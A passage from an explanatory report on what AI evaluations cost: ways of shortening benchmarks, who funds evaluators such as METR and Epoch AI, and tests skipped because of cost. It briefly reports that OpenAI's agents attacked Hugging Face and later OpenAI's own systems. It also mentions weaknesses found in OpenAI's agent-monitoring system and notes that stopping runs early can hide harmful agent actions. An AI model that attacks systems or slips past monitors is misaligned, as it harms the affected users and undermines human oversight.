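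Even the full HELM could not reliably identify the best model. When Perlitz and colleagues simulated other, equally valid selections of scenarios, the top two models swapped places 22% of the time. Scoring each dataset separately, instead of grouping related ones, reduced this to 14%. The team therefore recommends cutting questions rather than whole scenarios. It also found that, for a fixed number of calls, using a different question each time gives a more reliable result than repeating every question with three prompts.

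### Choosing the most informative questions

A tester can also look for questions that stand in for many others. In *Anchor Points* (2023), Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues studied six language tests in which the model picks an answer from a fixed set of labels. For many pairs of questions, models that were confident in the correct answer to one were also confident in the correct answer to the other, so a tester needs to ask only one of them. With 1 to 30 questions, the method ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt more accurately than random samples did. But it relies on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which developers of commercial models often don't reveal.

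Item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams such as the SAT, needs only a table of right and wrong answers. From that table it estimates both the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. A common version is:

> *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *P* is the chance that a model answers correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. The amount a question reveals about ability is:

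> information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

If *a* is 1, a question that the model answers correctly half the time gives 0.25 units of information, about five times the 0.0475 units from one it answers correctly 95% of the time. A correct answer to a very easy question is expected, so it adds little information. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred questions with a 50% pass rate therefore give a standard error of 0.2, and matching that with questions that have a 95% pass rate would take 526 of them.

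In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) shortened MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They took a version of this formula that includes several kinds of ability and fitted it to published results from about 300 models. This gave each question a set of numbers for its difficulty and the abilities it requires. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar numbers and kept the question nearest the centre of each group.

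A new model answers only those 100 questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. The formula also uses the answers to estimate the model's ability and predict how it would do on the other 13,900 questions. The final score is a weighted average of the two estimates.

On average this score was about 2 percentage points from the model's true MMLU score, and almost never more than 4 points off. For a model that scores 50%, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average, and a random sample of 400 by about 2. Choosing the questions carefully therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of about four. The remaining factor of 35 in the 140-fold reduction comes from accepting a less precise score.

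An average error of 2 points is small enough for tracking a model's progress during training, but too large for separating two leading models whose scores differ by a point.

### Why agentic tests shrink less

Agentic benchmarks have less room for cuts because they already have few tasks, and precision depends mainly on the number of tasks a model attempts. A hundred questions are less than 1% of MMLU, while CORE-Bench Hard has fewer than 50 tasks in total.

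Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. For an agent of average ability, such a task gives at least 84% of the maximum information. On seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would cut the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 if all tasks cost about the same; Hugging Face gives a factor of 2 to 3.5. For the six benchmarks with cost data, the median costs total $723 per agent, and the rule would save $447 of that.

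The shorter tests ranked agents in much the same order as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. In the study's hardest case, where the new agents used a scaffold missing from the earlier data, the best selection methods ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. The other 10% are probably mostly pairs with similar scores, and buyers often have to choose between such agents.

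The shorter tests were much worse at predicting agents' scores than their rankings. Ndzomga measures the accuracy of the predicted scores with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best selection methods, *R*² was 0.90 when the new agent could share a scaffold with earlier ones and 0.65 when its scaffold was new. *R*² fell below zero on Online Mind2Web, even though the ranking remained accurate. For example, if a new scaffold makes every agent about ten points worse on the selected tasks, their order stays the same but their predicted scores are wrong.

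Ndzomga argues that rankings are the better goal anyway, because faulty tasks and lenient graders already distort the scores on full benchmarks. A distortion that affects every agent equally leaves the ranking intact, but a lenient grader may help one agent more than another. A developer that has promised extra safeguards above a certain level of ability also needs scores, because a ranking doesn't show which models, if any, are above that level.

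*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 15 ways of choosing tasks on ten agentic benchmarks. The table shows the median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, using 100 of its 500 tasks.

| Method of choosing 100 tasks | Error in the estimated score | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3.3 points | 27 |
| Spread across software projects, kinds of problem and text lengths | 1.8 points | 29 |
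| Past success rate closest to 50% | 12.6 points | 40 |
| Hardest tasks, as judged by a language model | 25.8 points | 53 |

A typical agent passes 73% of the full benchmark but only about 60% of the tasks with past success rates near 50%, so testing on those tasks alone underestimates its score. The tasks that a language model rated hardest gave the worst estimate of the score but revealed nearly twice as many failures as a random sample, which makes them a good choice for a developer looking for faults to fix.

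Spreading the tasks across categories gave the best estimate on this benchmark. It cut the cost of evaluating GPT-5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, and the estimated score was 0.8 points off. The method doesn't require results from earlier agents, so it also works on a new benchmark.

But it can fail badly. On USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, its median error was 13.8 points, versus 4.2 for random samples. Random sampling's median error stayed below 6 points on all six benchmarks with more than 100 tasks, so random sampling is the safer choice when nobody has checked another method on the benchmark.

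### Stopping runs early

*EarlyEval*, the method Shi and colleagues developed, keeps every task but ends a run once its outcome seems clear. It learns from earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark. The team collected more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks and labelled the partial run up to each step with the full run's final result.

They trained two classifiers on this data, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use features such as how often the agent repeats an action, which errors it has encountered and whether any tests have passed. On SWE-bench Verified, they also compare the agent's work with the known solution. After each step of a new run, the classifiers estimate the probability of success and of failure. If either estimate reaches a set threshold, the run stops and the predicted result becomes the score for that task. The classifiers take less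 than a millisecond per step on an ordinary processor, so they add almost nothing to the cost.

The team tested the method on agents whose runs it had left out of the training data.

| Benchmark and threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 95% | 26% | 33% | 29% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 75% | 63% | 82% | 70% | 4.1 points |
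| Terminal-Bench, 90%, unfamiliar model | 25% | 43% | 28% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, 85%, unfamiliar scaffold | 18% | 29% | 17% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use), 90% | 23% | 44% | 29% | 0.9 points |

The method saves a larger share of input tokens than of steps because it cuts off the last steps, which have the longest input. If the 95% threshold cut the whole bill by 30%, a $715 pass through SWE-bench Verified would cost about $500. The actual saving may be smaller because much of the input the method avoids would have been cheap cached text.

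The errors tend to lower the best agents' scores. On Terminal-Bench, OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points, while the 37 agents lost 2.0 points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, the average agent gained 0.8 points, while the top three lost 0.2 to 1.4 points. One likely reason is that strong agents can recover from situations where weaker agents in the training data failed.

Part of the bias comes from the method itself. The classifier that predicts success was unreliable on Terminal-Bench and almost never stopped a run on Toolathlon, so the team ranked agents on those benchmarks using only the classifier that predicts failure. That classifier can err only by recording a success as a failure, which lowers the score. In a safety test, underestimating a frontier model is more dangerous than overestimating it. Shi and colleagues recommend *EarlyEval* for comparing versions of an agent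 during development, and full runs for published scores.

A tester could combine early stopping with a smaller set of tasks. If the smaller set removed 58% of the tasks, the median in Ndzomga's study, and early stopping saved 30% of the remaining cost, the tester would pay 29% of the original bill. In practice the saving would probably be smaller, because the smaller set keeps the tasks that about half of agents pass, and the outcomes of those tasks are likely to be the hardest to predict.

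### Forecasting from cheap runs

Testers could also save money by running a model on a small token budget and forecasting its score on a large one. AISI found that success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so a tester could measure the score at two small budgets and extrapolate to a larger one.

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of 355 runs with 2 million tokens and in 10.4% with 4 million, a gain of 5.4 points from one doubling. Reaching 50 million tokens takes another 3.6 doublings, so if each adds the same gain, the success rate would be about 30%. These runs would use at most 8% of the tokens allowed in the full test. But the forecast is based on only 37 successes, so its margin of error is about ±11 points even if the gain per doubling stays constant and the runs are independent.

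The line may not stay straight, since the curves McFadyen and colleagues measured flattened at different budgets. Two models with the same score on cheap runs could therefore score very differently on expensive ones.

If a model never succeeds on a small budget, as happens on AISI's simulated cyberattack below 30 million tokens, its success rate on a larger budget can't be extrapolated. Partial credit helps because a model can complete some of the attack's 32 steps long before it can complete them all. Cheap runs are therefore more useful for deciding which models need the full test than for replacing it.

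### New models and rare failures

A shortened test becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose a tester selects 100 questions that current models pass half the time, and a later model passes 95% of them. Those 100 questions provide only as much information about the later model as 19 questions that it would pass half the time.

Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates could become less accurate if models improve rapidly, or if a model fails easy questions but answers hard ones. The method remained accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology and finance. But the evidence on newer models covers a short period, since the recent models in the paper's main example all came out within three weeks of one another. The team recommends updating the questions and the fitted formula with results from newer models.

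Ndzomga also found that a sudden jump in ability can make a selection of tasks outdated, and recommends occasional full runs, with a new selection if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. This limits the savings for anyone testing frontier models, because the newest and most expensive models need the full runs.

Selecting medium-difficulty tasks also doesn't work when a benchmark has hardly any. On SciCode, only 4 of the 65 tasks had past success rates between 30% and 70%. A new frontier benchmark may have the same problem if existing models fail nearly everything. Most of the improvement in Ndzomga's rankings came from dropping the hardest tasks, which earlier agents had almost always failed, but a new ability would first show up on those tasks.

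Shortened tests are weakest at finding rare failures. If a model completes 100 tasks without a failure, the result rules out only failure rates above about 3%. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 10 of 14,000 questions, a random sample of 100 has only about a 7% chance of including any of those ten. Choosing harder questions might not help, because a model can also do something harmful during an easy task.

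Stopping early can hide harmful behaviour even when the prediction is correct. If an agent fixed a fault at step 23 and deleted a customer's files at step 40, a test that stopped at step 23 would record only the success.

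## Who pays for evaluations now?

The organisation that runs an evaluation often pays only part of its cost. When METR tests a new model, its donors pay for the staff and the developer usually supplies the tokens. When specialists from the consulting firm Accenture test Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for both the staff and the tokens. Government institutes spend public money, and commercial evaluators spend money from investors and customers. Staff budgets are easier to find than token budgets, because few of these organisations put a value on the tokens they receive for free.

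### What developers pay for

Developers' own tests may well be the largest evaluation expense, but Epoch AI's estimates of developers' spending don't list them separately. Developers' support for outside testers is better documented, though usually without amounts.

Much of that support is free access. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and all five have given it access and tokens. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they cover some of its running costs.

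METR's account of its funding doesn't give a value for these tokens, but a gift to another organization gives a rough idea of scale. In March 2026, OpenAI donated access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool, Codex, to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and isn't an evaluator. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the access at an estimated $120,000, three times the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

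METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens for evaluations. Testing every new leading model across checkpoints, as in the earlier example, would cost $2.1 million a year, which is 3% of the roughly $71 million that donors promised METR over six months of 2026. But unreleased models have no list price, so METR would still depend on developers for access to the checkpoints. METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models both give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

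An evaluator can test a public model without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that did not involve the developer. In such cases the evaluator presumably pays for the tokens or machines itself.

Developers also decide how long outsiders can use a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. NPR reports that it got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Without more time, extra free tokens would have been of limited use to SecureBio.

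If outsiders run a test on the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to read the questions. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that three Google DeepMind researchers describe a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this privacy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments. Keeping the questions private also protects the money an evaluator spent writing them.

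### Benchmarks and tests that developers commission

Some developers pay outsiders to build benchmarks or run tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* names four that have commissioned evaluation work from it.

| Developer | Work by Epoch AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing the FrontierMath benchmark | 2024–25 |
| OpenAI | Auditing FrontierMath's data | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Building a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems | 2026 |
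| Google DeepMind | Evaluating models | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluating its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath | 2026 |
| xAI | Evaluating models | 2025 |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |

OpenAI helped pay for a benchmark that Epoch AI uses to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Epoch AI has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and any agreements that give companies access to data. When it considers a partner, it also asks whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes.

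The list doesn't give the fees, but Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It reinvests any profit, mainly to subsidise its public research. A developer that pays for a private evaluation may therefore be helping to pay for public ones.

Donors have also paid for work on FrontierMath. In March 2025 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $70,000 to improve the benchmark. At $100 an hour, the grant would pay for 700 hours of expert time, less than a third of the roughly 2,500 needed to check every problem once. OpenAI's 2026 data audit may have been part of the benchmark's repair that year.

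Anthropic has gone further by funding an outside evaluator's staff. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay directly for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards.

Spread evenly over five years, Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, almost 15 times METR's total contributions in 2024. Anthropic can easily afford this, since $50 million a quarter is about 0.5% of its recent quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure.

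But an investment in "capacity" could include training staff, writing software and developing services that Accenture sells to other clients, so the amount that goes into testing Anthropic's models could be much smaller than $1 billion. Both companies have so far said only what they expect to invest.

METR also has a team with employee-like access to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier said METR and other nonprofits planned to fund such pilots with their own money. Two outside teams are therefore examining Anthropic, which pays for one of them, while METR's donors fund the other.

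### Governments as testers and customers

Government institutes run their own tests and also pay for outside help. UK AISI is a partner of METR and one of its donors. The European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees general-purpose models, has a contract with METR for technical assistance in assessing the risk of people losing control of AI. METR says this contract provides a small part of its income.

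Epoch AI advised the same office in 2026 and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024–25. These arrangements seem to pay mostly for staff, since they cover advice and methods rather than large numbers of evaluation runs.

Staff probably account for most of the cost of the institutes' own tests as well. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each in tokens, so at $100 an hour, one day of a specialist's time costs as much as 80 runs. Tokens would make up a larger share of the cost in tests that use far more of them, such as runs with a limit of a billion tokens.

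Recent laws leave developers to pay for evaluations. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, MINT Lab reports. These audits will check whether a developer complies with the law, so they may involve few new tests of its models.

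In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to let evaluators work inside their companies. That requirement would greatly increase demand for evaluators' staff, regardless of who paid them.

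### Nonprofit evaluators and their donors

METR's funding has risen sharply. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. The figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but even spread over three years, $71 million would provide almost $24 million a year, well above the 2024 total.

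METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large institutional grant came through The Audacious Project, part of the conference organisation TED. METR refuses money from AI companies, including from OpenAI for its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face.

METR now refuses any donation that a frontier company's employee makes or directs, but its rules used to be looser. Barnes wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding.

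This money mainly pays for people. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, wrote in the same post that the organization's main limit was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising affected hiring because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR has since raised far more, but it was still struggling to hire enough researchers in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

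METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has raised more than $1.4 million in commitments per full-time employee. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments would pay for 14 such areas for a year, which suggests that METR is now limited more by a shortage of people than of money.

Epoch AI has a much narrower base of donors. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a published amount total about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of this, or 96%. Its latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is nearly as large as all its earlier ones combined. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would have to replace almost all of its large donations.

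Most of these grants are for general support, so they also pay for research on other subjects, such as data centres. The clearest figure for compute is a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for Epoch AI's compute budget. The attempts on the Erdős problems with GPT-6 Astra cost more than $220,000, over a third of that grant. The remaining $380,000 would pay to test four models for the MirrorCode leaderboard at the high estimate of $86,000 per model. Even a well-funded evaluator therefore can't run its most expensive benchmarks on every release unless it gets free tokens or moves money from other work.

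Developers can also contribute to other evaluators in kind, as OpenAI does by supplying computing to Apollo Research. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce (a nonprofit) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. thezvi thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

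Evaluators funded by donations can still have financial ties to the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of these evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Epoch AI has a more direct link, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

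### Companies that sell evaluations

LMArena runs a website where people use AI models and give feedback on them. LMArena (2026) announced in a press release that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluation services to developers and other businesses, and it names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with.

LMArena launched its first paid product in September 2025. By December, customers were using its services at a rate of more than $30 million a year, over twice what METR received in contributions in 2024. That figure is a recent rate of use scaled up to a year, not what customers paid over twelve months. LMArena also has an unusual advantage in grading, because more than 5 million people use its site each month and it can collect their judgements without hiring an expert for each one.

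Vals AI builds tests of professional work, such as industry-specific tasks. In August 2026 it raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in LMArena. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, so the round comes to about $1.3 million per employee, close to METR's figure.

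Vals AI reports that its revenue has grown to eight times its 2025 total. This is hard to interpret without the 2025 figure, which may have been small because the company has only eight people. Vals AI argues that investors have put trillions into producing intelligence and comparatively little into measuring it, and that developers too often build or run the benchmarks for their own models. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the sums in this section support its claim about investment.

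Commercial customers mostly buy tests that help them choose or improve a product, and these tests may not cover the dangers that METR or AISI look for. LMArena says developers use its results to improve their models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, complained in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations look only at performance. He said they often don't measure how frequently a model introduces security flaws into software, for example, or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it would benefit from demand for broader tests, but a test that checks only whether code works does leave security flaws unmeasured.

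### Universities

University teams have produced some of the most detailed public evaluations with much less money. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and HELM each reported model costs of about $40,000, and developers covered HELM's with free credits. Neither figure includes salaries. One person working full time for three months at $100 an hour would cost $48,000, more than either project's model costs. The institutions and grants that pay academic researchers therefore probably cover more of the total cost than these figures suggest.

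Universities can also pay for evaluation as investors. The University of California's investment office co-led LMArena's $150 million funding round.

### The known amounts

In the table, "not stated" means that the source describes the payment or gift without giving an amount.

| Payer | What it pays for | Latest known amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own tests: staff and computing | No separate figure | Epoch AI's spending estimates |
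| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon | Tokens and model access for METR | Not stated | METR |
| OpenAI | Tools and computing for Apollo Research | Not stated | thezvi |
| OpenAI | FrontierMath's development and data audit | Not stated | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Evaluation capacity, including Accenture's staff | At least $1 billion expected over five years | Anthropic |
| Accenture | Evaluation capacity | At least $1 billion expected over five years | Anthropic |
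| UK AISI | A donation to METR | Not stated | METR |
| European AI Office | Technical assistance from METR | Not stated; a small part of METR's income | METR |
| METR's donors | Mainly staff | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | CNBC |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI's general costs | $22.7 million (October 2026) | Epoch AI |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI's computing | $600,000 (July 2026) | Epoch AI |
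| Vals AI's investors | Expanding the company | $40 million (August 2026) | Pulse 2.0 |
| LMArena's investors | Its website, technical staff and research | $150 million (January 2026) | LMArena |
| LMArena's customers | Evaluation services | Over $30 million a year, at the December 2025 rate | LMArena |

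## What goes untested because of cost?

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for a report that METR published in August 2026. They studied the behaviour of the company's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, the month before. The investigators used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for calls to a model. In a post of 14 October 2026 on alignment assessment, METR estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would have used more than $10 million.

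Staff usually cost an evaluator more than tokens do, but in this case the tokens cost far more. If all three people worked eight hours on each of the six days, their time on site would cost $14,400 at $100 an hour, about a twenty-eighth of the $400,000 in credits. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, presumably to search the agents' records. If those records ran to a billion tokens and a model read all of them at $4 per million, answering one question would cost $4,000, and a hundred such questions would use up the credits.

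The six days cost about $67,000 each, so two months at the same rate would cost $4 million. METR's estimate is two and a half times that, so it must include more intensive work as well as more days. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and both would add to the cost.

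OpenAI bore the cost of serving the model, which was probably less than $400,000. Stan writes that OpenAI provided the credits free, while the investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, write that they took no payment from OpenAI. Both statements can be true because METR accepts free tokens but not fees.

The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR's budget is unlikely to explain these gaps, since OpenAI supplied the tokens. One reader, commenting on the version of the report posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access". If that reader is right, the terms limited the inquiry in a way that more credits would not have fixed.

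OpenAI's own inquiry suggests that METR's $10 million estimate is realistic. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate the attack, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $7.5 million, about 19 times the value of the credits METR used. The comparison is rough because OpenAI was also assessing the damage its agents had done. Buying $10 million of credits itself would take METR 14% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that its *Updates* reports for six months of 2026, so it could afford one such inquiry but not one for every serious incident.

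### Tests cut to save money

The table shows three other cases in which cost was the direct reason for a smaller test. Testers also save money by setting small token budgets, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

| Test | Cost of the full version | What testers can run or ran instead | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $20,000 expected for Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | The most expensive model |
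| LoopsBench | Up to $11,354 per pass | A quarter of the tasks | Three-quarters of the tasks |
| PaperBench | $9,680 for one agent | PaperBench Code-Dev, for about $4,200 | Whether the code runs and reproduces the paper's results |

According to Hugging Face, OpenAI built PaperBench Code-Dev because many groups could not afford the full PaperBench benchmark. On the cheaper version, an agent can earn credit for plausible code that crashes or that produces different numbers from the paper's. A group with $10,000 can test either two agents on Code-Dev or one on the full benchmark.

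Free credits may also influence which models testers leave out. The Princeton University team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard thanks OpenAI and Google for credits to evaluate those companies' models. It doesn't mention credits from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.1 is the model missing from Online Mind2Web. If Anthropic gave none, the team had to find other money to test some of the most expensive models in its study.

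The team says it has paused adding new models to the leaderboard so it can measure reliability. The token bill for a single set of runs would not have been a large obstacle. At the main analysis's average of $214 per pass, running a new model once on all nine benchmarks would cost about $1,900. Eight runs on each benchmark would cost $15,400 per model, or about $108,000 a year for seven new leading models. Cost may have made it harder to add models and measure their reliability at the same time, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the pause. Anyone who wants comparable results for later models now has to run the tests themselves.

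### One run per task

A tester might run a benchmark only once to save money, since one pass is enough to produce a score. For OSWorld-Pro, NVIDIA's test of computer tasks, Wang and colleagues report token costs of $0.15 to $9.56 per task, depending on the model. One pass through the 305 tasks therefore costs between $46 and $2,916 per model before grading. Running all 14 models once costs about $12,800, plus roughly $3,500 for the model grader. Five passes for all 14 would cost about $81,500, including grading.

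With one run per task, a score of 75% on OSWorld-Pro has a margin of error of about ±5 points. Six of the 14 models scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, so one run per task can't reliably rank them. Extra runs cost much more for some models than for others. Including grading, $3,200 would pay for one run per task with GPT-5.6 Sol or almost eight with GPT-5.6 Luna. A tester with the same budget for each model would get the least precise scores for the most expensive ones, which are often the models people most want to know about.

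A single run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Hugging Face reports that errors in the test environment affected roughly 40% of the leaderboard's runs on CORE-Bench and AssistantBench, a set of web tasks. If a website failed to load, a second run might succeed and show that the agent was not at fault. Without a second run, staff have to spend time reading the log to find out.

### Time, rate limits and access

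More money alone would not have solved some of the problems that testers described to Axios in July 2026. Researchers sometimes had only days with a new model. They often had to share a single connection to it with other testers, and the developer limited how fast they could use it. They quickly reached the limit and could not run large or thorough tests before the release.

A rate limit also caps what a tester can spend:

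> maximum spending = tokens allowed per minute × minutes of access × price per token

Suppose a developer allows 2 million tokens a minute and four testers share them equally. In four days, each tester can use 2.88 billion tokens. At $1 per million, that costs $2,880, and a larger budget wouldn't buy any more. In UK AISI's capture-the-flag suite, 355 runs averaging 10 million tokens each would take about 3.55 billion, so each tester could complete only about four-fifths of the suite.

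Some affordable tests take too long. Epoch AI's 19-day coding run cost $2,600, but it would not have fitted into the four days SecureBio had to test GPT-6 Astra.

A theft from METR suggests that large evaluators can have plenty of tokens for public models and still face limits on unreleased ones. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen a key to its account for public models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice at first because it was used to using large volumes of tokens. It was also used to "lots of weird rate limits and API errors" from testing models before release, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*.

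The stolen credits were worth 50% more than the credits METR used in its inquiry at OpenAI. An evaluator that had to ration its tokens would probably have noticed the loss sooner. A university team that pays for its own tokens is in a very different position.

METR is also short of researchers, Business Standard reports, and some of its work needs skilled staff more than computing power. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $24,000, about 6% of the value of the credits used in the Hugging Face inquiry.

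METR has also published fewer evaluations of individual models as its funding has grown. It lists nine for 2025, some covering more than one model, but only two for 2026 up to late September, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR did more work of other kinds in 2026, including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so it didn't necessarily do less overall. Still, the drop suggests that more funding doesn't automatically lead to more models being tested.

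Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream" of the same problem. Developers give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This explains the short windows and limited access well, since a developer could give testers more time and a higher rate limit if it chose to. It explains expensive benchmarks less well, because even if a developer gives away tokens, someone still has to pay the experts who write the tasks and check the answers.

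### Does cost prevent outside scrutiny?

The EvalEval Coalition argued on Hugging Face in April 2026 that cost has become a barrier to holding developers accountable. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, takes 18 evaluations, which cost $171,000 at $9,500 each. Universities don't usually set aside research computing money for this, and a single run of the GAIA benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

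The coalition says that academic groups, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach their technical limits. If only developers can afford reliable scores on the most expensive tests, they become the main judges of their own models. Outside checks would then be partial or absent unless someone subsidised them.

The coalition sees this as an extension of the gap in computing power between industry and universities. It cites a 2023 study in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that industry's AI models in 2021 were 29 times as large as academic ones. About 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. These figures show that universities had fallen behind in building models and keeping researchers, but they don't measure how many evaluations universities have abandoned. The coalition argues mainly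 from prices, and its argument applies better to universities and journalists than to METR, which has large donations and free tokens.

Falling prices weaken the argument, but only for some questions. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a $171,000 study might cost $17,000 to $34,000 a year later if it used newer models that perform as well. The saving helps a researcher who wants to know whether AI can replicate scientific papers, but not someone who has to test a particular model to check its developer's claims.

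Shortening tests also helps less where costs are highest. Testers usually cut agentic tests by a factor of two or three, and with a cut that size, running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would still cost $107,000 to $160,000.

But checking a developer's claim can be much cheaper than ranking several models. Suppose a developer reports that its model passes 80% of the tasks in a benchmark, but the true figure is 60%. An outsider who runs about 36 randomly chosen tasks once each has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3.26 per task, this costs about $117. If the true figure is 75%, the outsider needs about 530 tasks for the same chance, which cost about $1,700.

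A university or newspaper can afford to catch a developer's gross exaggeration about a public model, as long as it has the tasks and scaffold the developer used. Catching a small exaggeration costs far more, as does looking for a dangerous ability that the developer hasn't reported.

Whether money or access limits testing depends largely on when the testing takes place. Once a model is on sale, anyone can pay to use it, and the price may keep a university from running PaperBench 18 times. The coalition's argument is most convincing for testing at this stage, especially by groups without free credits. Before release, the developer decides who can test the model, how fast and for how long. METR could not have stayed at OpenAI for two months without the company's permission, even with $10 million of its own to spend.

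## Should developers pay the evaluators who test them?

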